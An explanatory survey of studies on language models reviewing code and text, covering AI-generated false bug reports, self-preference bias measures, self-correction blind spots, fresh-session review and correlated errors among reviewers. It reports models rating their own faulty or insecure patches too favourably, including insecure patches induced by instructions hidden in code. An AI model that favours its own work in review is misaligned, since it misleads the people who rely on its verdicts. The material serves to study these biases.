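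False alarms burden the people who receive them. Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. This is only a rough guide to how many comments are right, because people sometimes ignore good advice and follow bad advice. But it suggests that a reviewer tuned to avoid false alarms can keep its users' attention.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, fared much worse. They used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Citing posts by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that AI-written submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The maintainers closed the reward programme permanently. In March 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had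 increased submissions beyond what its staff could check.

These rewards gave people the same incentive as a reviewing model that is rewarded for finding real faults and isn't penalized for reporting false ones. Someone could easily have a model produce many reports, submit them all and collect a reward if one turned out to be real. The 5% figure therefore reflects people's choices about what to submit as well as the models' errors, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would reject sound code.

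Agarwal responded to the flood of false reports by having AI agents look for faults in the reports themselves. In a month of work on security software, compilers and technical standards, some agents proposed flaws and others had instructions to refute them. The process, which also included practical tests, eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 proposed flaws. It led to four entries in the standard catalogue of security vulnerabilities, three public and one still under embargo when Agarwal wrote. Agarwal did not run the process without the instruction to refute, so the instruction's separate effect is unknown. In one case, even the refuting agents endorsed a flaw in OpenSSL that didn't exist.

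Telling a reviewer to refute a bug report pushes it towards saying that the code is safe, so its mistakes can hide real flaws. Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a library for managing colour in images, because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, then found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough. The flaw became one of the three public entries. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the refuting agents dismissed.

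## How models score their own text against the text of others

A reviewer's verdict can also depend on who wrote the text. Developers often use the same model to write answers and judge them, and the model may favour its own. This counts as self-preference only if the model rates its text higher than the quality warrants, because sometimes its own answer is better and choosing it is correct.

### Separating bias from quality

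The simplest measure of self-preference is the score a model gives its own answers minus the score it gives other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, object that this makes any model that writes good answers look biased. Their alternative, the DBG score, uses "gold" judges that wrote none of the answers. It is the win rate of the model's answers when the model judges, minus their win rate when the gold judges do.

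Suppose that a strong model and a weak model each judge their own answers to 100 questions against a rival's.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers that the model prefers, of 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Own answers that the gold judges prefer, of 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Naive measure (own wins minus rival's wins) | +40 | −20 |
| DBG score | −5 | +15 |

By the naive measure, the strong model appears biased towards its own answers and the weak one appears modest. The DBG score reverses this, because the strong model slightly undervalues its answers and the weak one overvalues its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a real case in which the two measures disagree. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, but the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%.

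The gold judges were three other language models. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled questions and gave the stronger of two models a win rate of 66%, while the annotators gave it 63%. A DBG score of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that a model favors its own text.

The DBG score can also mistake poor judgement for bias. Let a be the share of questions on which the model's own answer is better, u the share of its worse answers that it votes for, and m the share of its better answers that it votes against. Then

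DBG = (1 − a) × u − a × m

A judge that picks answers by coin toss has no preference, and its u and m are both 50%. But its DBG score is +42 points if its own answers are better on 8% of the questions, and −42 if they are better on 92%.

This may explain why Chen, Wang and colleagues found a DBG score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, but only 2.1 points for the 14B version. They concluded that larger models are less biased, but a small model that guessed would produce the same pattern.

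### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate guessing from self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer from another model. The judge compared its answer with the reference in both orders, and the researchers recorded the average probability that it voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and repeated the comparison. If the judge votes for the third model's answer as often as for its own, authorship isn't affecting the vote.

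They applied this test to four earlier experiments on self-preference, covering 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. The table shows some of the results. (The figures for another model's answers follow from the other two columns.)

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
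| Qwen2.5 32B | General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers to a third of the mathematics problems, but it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so the first figure does not by itself show self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference across the experiments. After accounting for this uncertainty, the bias disappeared or reversed in 44% of the experiments, and the results of about half were no longer statistically significant.

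The 89.6% matches the average percentage reduction across the 50 combinations of model and task outside news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100%, because the judge favoured other models' bad answers over its own. Counting them as 100% would lower the average to about 85%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

However, "uncertainty" may not be the right name for all of it, because a judge that is confidently wrong about a fact would also vote for both wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges' votes were about as uncertain for another model's answer as for the judge's own. This suggests that authorship didn't change how sure the judge was, but it doesn't show that the judge was usually unsure.

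The remaining bias is largest in the bigger models. On multiple-choice questions, the difference rises steadily across the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. On general instructions, the 0.5B model showed no self-preference, while the 14B and 32B models showed 9.2 and 11.9 points. The DBG scores suggested the opposite pattern. But larger models also give fewer wrong answers, so they have fewer chances to favour one. The 72B model gave 50 wrong multiple-choice answers, compared with 173 for the 3B model.

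The test can't rule out that the substituted answer was better or worse than the judge's own. Both had lost to the reference, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. This could explain GPT-4's result on news summaries, because the substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. Worse substitutes could make a judge falsely appear to prefer its own answers. A large distortion is less likely on average, because the substitutes came from models with success rates similar to the judge's.

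For open-ended tasks, other language models labeled which answer was worse. Some of the larger differences are based on few cases, such as 20 wrong answers for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics. The test shows that a judge treats its own bad answers differently, but not why.

### Self-preference in newer models

Two studies of more recent models also control for quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each answer received from its own author with its average rank from the other seven models. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model does not appear to favour itself merely because its answers are good.

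All eight models, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Random guessing doesn't easily explain these figures, because it would raise the ranks of a weak model's answers and lower those of a strong model's. But the figures may partly reflect different standards. A model that treats doses as part of a good medical answer will include them when it writes and reward them when it judges. It would then rank its own answers highly without favoring them for being its own, and the other seven judges aren't necessarily right about what doctors need.

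Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found no such uniform pattern. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They then counted how often a model chose its own answer over an equal one regardless of which was shown first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when two other models had written the pair.

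Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points against itself.

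The equal pairs may not be quite equal, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the permitted gap. On difficult cases, human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs about 80% of the time. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a real difference in quality that the scoring models missed.

### Why a model might favour its own text

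A model might recognise its own writing and reward it. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. This was a correlation, so a third factor, such as familiar wording, could have produced both. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their substitution test to the same kind of summaries, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 favoured its own losing summaries over those of other models.

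A model might instead favour wording that is familiar to it, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. An early study by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that models gave low-perplexity text higher ratings than people did.

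*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this explanation. In 9,312 trials, judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers. No judge saw its own answers, but some answers came from another model in its family. Text from the judge's family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, and other text about 4. Adjusting for this difference removed 61% of the judges' preference for their own family.

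Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused 61% of the preference. Models of the same family probably choose similar content as well as similar phrasing, and both make the text easier to predict. A smaller but statistically significant preference remained after the adjustment.

Another possible cause is that a model makes the same mistakes when it judges as when it writes. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write this in its answer and then approve it as a judge. It would approve the same mistake in anyone's text, so it isn't favouring itself, but its review of its own answer is still wrong.

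Roytburg and colleagues partly tested whether shared mistakes explained the remaining bias by substituting only wrong answers that reached the same conclusion as the judge's own. If they did, the bias should have disappeared. Averaged over three sets of objective questions, it stayed at about 12 points for Qwen2.5 32B, fell from 13 to 8 for Qwen2.5 72B and rose from 4 to 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. A shared conclusion therefore can't explain all of the bias in these models, although the judge might still have agreed more with its own reasoning than with different reasoning that led to the same mistake.

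A judge model's preference for its own family could come from familiar wording or shared mistakes, since related models often have similar training. Awuni and colleagues found this preference in all four families. Judges supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Naively comparing how a single judge treats different families would have given Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi almost none, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

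Other studies disagree about which families show the preference:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that models built on Qwen tended to favour one another.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen 72B was 2.78 points harsher on its own family than other judges were.
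- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 judges' own families, although each gave its own family slightly higher scores on one of two measures.

Where these studies report the size of the effect, it is mostly a few points, so differences in task and method could easily change its direction. Some other faults in the same judges are larger. In the trials by Awuni and colleagues, the judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

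### Being told who wrote a text

A judge may react to an author's name even if it would not have recognised the writing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of having produced something from the effect of being told so. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since every selection drew on the same sentences, no model could favour its own phrasing. The models' choices still differed, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

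Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly all the other judges also ranked its selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to almost zero when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. A separate analysis that kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to vary among them found no significant self-preference.

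In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired a judge's own selection with one from another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed each selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half the labels were false. The table shows the average scores.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
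| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. But this experiment could hardly have found an effect of real authorship, because the researchers had paired selections to which the judge had earlier given similar scores. If a judge had overrated its own selection, that selection would have been paired with a better one from another model. The evidence that authorship alone had no effect therefore comes from the first experiment.

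Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for selections labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both.

The effect was weaker when the ten models judged research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility.

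Chae and colleagues see their first experiment as evidence against familiarity as a cause, because a model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But the wording was the same for everyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about familiar phrasing. Judges did favour their own work when Ansari and colleagues gave them full prose without labels. This contrast fits the idea that phrasing matters, but the studies differ in many other ways.

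Labelling text with a real model name can have a different effect from labelling it "your own". When Ansari and colleagues labelled each medical answer with the name of the model that wrote it, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A model may not recognise its product name as its own, or it may try to avoid appearing biased. Names also carry reputations, and Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several judges and the label "Gemini" lowered them.

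### Hiding the author and splitting the judgement

The cheapest remedy is to leave authorship out of the prompt. This matters most in self-review, where the software may present a draft to the model as "your answer". Removing the label prevents the kind of shift that Chae and colleagues measured, but it can't remove a preference that comes from the text itself. (It also won't necessarily help a model notice errors while it revises its own draft.)

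Rewriting the text hides more about who wrote it. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", before the models judged them. The table shows their examples.

| Judge | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
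| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

These gains may not all come from hiding the author. If DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker answer more than the stronger one, the two would be closer in quality, and the DBG score of a judge that often guesses would have fallen anyway. Substituting other models' answers before and after rewriting would show how much of the gain comes from hiding the author.

Rewriting also requires an extra model call for every answer and may change the content. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked for changes in content by comparing numerical representations of the texts, which overlapped heavily, but such a check could miss a changed number or a lost "not". A judge that sees only the rewritten version can't assess how clearly the original was written.

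Some judges may show little self-preference to begin with. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing answers would reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated that set-up on reading-comprehension questions with three judges. Two were already less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for those of other models. The third, Llama 4 Scout, had a remaining self-preference of 6.5 points.

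Yang and colleagues changed the judging procedure rather than the text. Their judge picks the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer picked on at least three of the five wins. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to decide five narrow questions than one general question.

Yang and colleagues tested this procedure on four models with strong self-preference and reduced it by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9, so the reduction for the other three must have averaged less than 20%. The procedure needs no retraining, but it takes more compute because the judge makes five choices instead of one. Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers.

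Asking the model to reason before giving its verdict was less dependable. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased self-preference. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, it raised the remaining bias of Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics from 9.4 to 18.9 points but eliminated the same model's bias on multiple-choice questions.

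## How models overlook errors in their own drafts

A reviewer that scores finished answers usually sees only the answers. When a model checks a draft it has just written, the conversation still contains its reasoning and assumptions, which all support the draft. The model also checks the draft with the same knowledge it used to write it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted errors in programs and documents, including one in a Python function that counts business days. Python numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, but the function treats only 6 and above as the weekend, so it counts Saturdays as business days. Suppose a model had written this bug. If it usually gets the numbering right, it might catch the bug in a fresh session, where nothing else in the conversation supports the code. If it consistently numbers Monday as 1, it would probably approve the code in a fresh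 session too, because 6 would then be Saturday. A different model might get the numbering right. Testing the function on dates that include a Saturday would expose the bug in either case.

A model can review its own draft in the session where it wrote it or in a fresh one, or a different model can review it. Moving the same model to a fresh session shows the effect of the context. Replacing it with a different model in a fresh session shows the effect of the knowledge and habits that the writer and reviewer shared. An experiment that changes the session and the model at once can't separate these effects.

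### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own output. One of the simplest items is the question "What is 1 + 1?" with the answer 3. Tsui put that answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's error but stops writing without correcting the error in its own reply.

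The table shows how often 14 open-weight models without reasoning training reached the right answer on average.

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics with planted errors (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model answers (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

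Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportional drop between the two positions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For school mathematics, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The average across all models and tests was 64.5%, which means that models recovered from an error in their own reply only about a third as often as from the same error in a user's message. The figure is not the share of their own errors that models miss.

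Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't start doing so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to their training examples. In five common datasets for non-reasoning models, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction. In two large reasoning datasets, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

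The blind spot was small or even negative in reasoning models. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. With reasoning off, adding "Wait" raised the rate from 11.7% to 86.8%.

Nobody asked the models in Tsui's test to check anything, so it only partly tests self-review. A user's message containing a wrong answer prompts the model to respond to it, whereas a model continuing its own reply can just finish. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to where the error appears in the conversation and doesn't claim that authorship causes it.

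The errors were also planted, and a capable model would rarely make many of them. Tsui separately showed three small models their own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In the other cases, a model may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or noticed the error and then given another wrong answer. For small models at least, moving a draft out of the model's own reply would probably leave most of its real errors uncorrected.

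### Same-session and fresh-session review

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for real software problems and rate how correct each patch was. The models gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in the next turn, or in a fresh conversation where the patch appeared in a user's message. The software's own tests determined which patches worked.

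In the fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working patch would score higher than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn and 89% in the same reply. Under the bell-curve assumptions, d′ drops from about 3.3 in the fresh conversation to 2.0 in the next turn and 1.7 in the same reply. The models raised their scores more for faulty patches than for working ones, so a developer couldn't fully correct the problem by moving the threshold.

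The effect depended on the model having written the patch. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patch as if the reviewer had written it, the figure stayed at 99%. A developer who tests a self-reviewer on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore miss the problem. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written a patch typically changed its average risk rating by less than half a point out of ten.

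In another test, instructions that the researchers hid in the code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when they reviewed it as their own earlier output. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer did not consistently reduce the bias. This is consistent with Tsui's result for reasoning models, because recovering from an error while writing is a different task from rating a finished patch.

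Song found a smaller benefit from a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model reviewed them in four ways. F1 combines the two shares in the middle columns.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported faults that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
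| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, draft and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single same-session review (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had claimed an advantage over both. Song later found that the records for one of the three single-review runs might not be genuine model output, because 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Including that run would make the advantage over a single review significant (p = 0.043).

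Language differences complicate even the clearer result. The fresh sessions reviewed the Korean material in English, the same-session reviews were in Korean, and the scoring software relied partly on matching Korean keywords. Some faults counted as false alarms may also have been real faults that nobody had planted.

Tests with planted errors may also understate how much a fresh session helps, because those errors didn't come from mistaken assumptions in the conversation. That could explain why Khullar and colleagues, whose models judged their own mistakes, found a larger effect.

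### Review by a different model

A fresh session removes the earlier conversation but not the model's mistaken beliefs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems. It compared how models reviewed their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from other families. The reviewer saw only the problem and the answer.

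Lu and colleagues measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing answers until the reviewer accepted one:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If 60% of answers are right, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the reviewer instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 9 points.

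Self-review produced the smallest gains, and review by a model from another family produced the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

But the comparison favours review across families. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from reviewing itself, while a weaker model that is right half the time can gain up to 50 from the same reviewer. A strong model's remaining errors are probably also harder to spot than a weak model's. A fairer test would give the same answers to the model that wrote them and to an equally capable model from another family.

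Many reasoning models also check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model has already missed any errors left in such an answer once, so a second check by the same model may add little.

Reviewers helped more with Sudoku, logic and mathematics than with factual questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid by following the rules, even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle, but checking the answer to a factual question about chemistry takes roughly the same knowledge as answering it.

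### Whether authors resist corrections

A model that overlooks an error might still accept a correction. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a particular word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each one, found an edit that fixed the fault without breaking another instruction, according to the program. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a model from a different family judged the same edit in a new one.

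Across 85 drafts from four models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) is not clear evidence that authorship matters in either direction. In an earlier pilot with 27 drafts, both groups had an acceptance rate of 84%.

Because the fresh model always came from another family, the test can't separate the effect of authorship from differences in strictness between models. The author models' rejection rates ranged only from 13.7% to 17.5%, while the fresh models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. A very strict fresh model could hide an author model's reluctance to accept a fix.

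When authors rejected a fix, they named a flaw in it 38 of 39 times. One objected that an edit included the required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme. The program doesn't check rhymes, so some of these objections may have been right.

This result is compatible with the failures Khullar and colleagues found, because an edit shows the model where the draft might be wrong. Guey and Bougault also tested only valid fixes, so a model that accepted every edit would have looked perfect.

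### When reconsidering makes an answer worse

Every item in Tsui's test began with an error, so the models had only something to gain from changing course. In practice, a model that reconsiders may abandon a right answer. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review, b the share of right answers that the review breaks and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

accuracy after the review = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × f

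If a review makes 5% of right answers wrong and corrects 20% of wrong ones, it raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 57.5%, but it lowers the accuracy of a model that starts at 90% to 87.5%, because that model has many more right answers to lose.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models reconsider their answers without outside feedback. The table shows three of the models on three tasks: finding values that satisfy a logical formula, hard multiple-choice reasoning questions and expert-level multiple-choice questions. (The last two columns follow from the reported shares of answers that changed.)

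| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| | Reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| | Expert questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Logical formulas | 78.6% | 92.7% | 1% | 68% |
| | Reasoning | 39.0% | 42.8% | 8% | 11% |
| | Expert questions | 13.5% | 20.0% | 63% | 17% |
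| Gemini Pro | Logical formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| | Reasoning | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3% | 25% |
| | Expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions and Gemini 3 Pro for the rest.)

Reconsidering mostly helped, and it helped most with the logical formulas, which are hard to solve but easy to check. On the expert questions, the models changed many right answers to wrong ones, but accuracy was as low as 11%, so some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Unlike the other prompts, those for the reasoning and expert questions also required the models to write an explicit critique before revising, which may have led them to change more answers.

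Models sometimes seem to change an answer just because they were asked to reconsider it. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved.

A challenge from a user can do more harm than a neutral request. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new information led models to abandon right answers, but neither these challenges nor repeating the question corrected wrong ones. *Who Flips?* (2026) points out that a sentence such as "I think you're wrong" provides evidence but also expresses disagreement, so a model may change its answer out of deference.

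### Repeated cycles of review and revision

Developers sometimes have a model review and revise its draft several times. If b and f stay the same in every cycle, accuracy moves towards

f / (f + b)

With the same example rates of 5% and 20%, this limit is 80%, whatever the model's initial accuracy. A model that starts at 50% rises to 57.5% after one cycle and 63.1% after two, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 85.6%. Real rates probably change between cycles, because errors that survive one review are likely to be harder to find in the next. But the formula shows why more cycles can make a weak model more accurate and a strong one less accurate.

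*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a large benefit from repeated reflection. On 500 difficult school mathematics problems, a Claude model made 148 errors and detected only 10% of them, but repeated reflection corrected 61%, or about 90. Overall accuracy would still fall if the process also made more than about a quarter of the 352 correct answers wrong.

In the same study, the strongest of the three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors, 17%, while the weaker two corrected shares 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. The strongest model made only 30 errors, so 17% is five corrections. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a strong model's remaining errors are harder for it to recognise.

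Repeating a review can also make it noisier. In Song's experiment, a second review in the same session matched fewer planted errors than a single review, and a smaller share of the faults it reported matched planted errors, although the difference in F1 was not significant in the run that Song tested. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Guey and Bougault, found that repeated self-refinement amplified models' bias towards their own output in translation, constrained writing and reasoning. A model's rising scores for its own successive drafts are therefore weak evidence that the text is improving.

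### What external feedback changes

A test result gives the model information that doesn't depend on its own beliefs. It can also protect right answers, because the model needs to revise only answers that fail the test. If the test is perfect, b is zero. The model that started at 90% and fixes 20% of its wrong answers would then rise to 92% after one cycle and 93.6% after two, instead of falling.

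Stav and colleagues note that some of the improvements reported in early self-correction experiments relied on reference labels. If the software uses these labels to stop a model from revising its correct answers, the experiment can't show how well the model would decide for itself when to stop.

Feedback helps only if it is right and the model uses it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, hints about the location of an error made all three models worse, but the hints came from a model and may have been wrong. Tyen and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that models could correct reasoning errors they had been unable to find once they were told where the errors were. Models can also resist correct feedback, as they did in a study by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that Guey and Bougault cite.

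To catch some errors, a reviewer has to check a source rather than run a test. Song had fresh sessions of the model review the cross-context review paper itself. One session found 15 errors, including figures that differed between the abstract and the tables. But it missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, which a later session found when it focused on checking the references. A reviewer can spot inconsistent figures by reading the paper, but it generally needs to look up a reference to know who wrote it.

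Tests can also miss errors, especially if the same model writes them. A test that runs the business-day function on a Saturday would catch a mistake about Python's weekday numbering. But if the model had misread the requirement to mean that Saturdays count, it would write the same mistake into the test, and the faulty function would pass.

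## What agreement among several reviewers shows

Developers often combine several reviewers and follow the majority, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes, because their agreement adds little evidence when they share a mistaken belief.

### Why shared errors make votes count for less

Suppose three reviewers each judge 80% of items correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 89.6% of items (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they always err on the same items, the majority is right on only 80%, the same as a single reviewer.

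The correlation between two reviewers' errors, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. If two reviewers are each wrong on 20% of items, they are both wrong on 4% of items when their errors are independent and on 13.6% when ρ is 0.6.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent reviewers whose average verdict would be as reliable as the panel's. For n reviewers with an average correlation of ρ, it is

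effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from survey research, where ten interviews on one street give less information about a country than ten in different towns. Three reviewers with a ρ of 0.6 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4 votes. Ten count as about 1.6, and adding more can't raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how the reviewers' errors overlap, so the formula alone doesn't give it. Suppose the three reviewers all give the same verdict on 60% of items, as if copying a single reviewer, and judge the rest independently. Then ρ is 0.6 and the majority is right on 83.8% of items.

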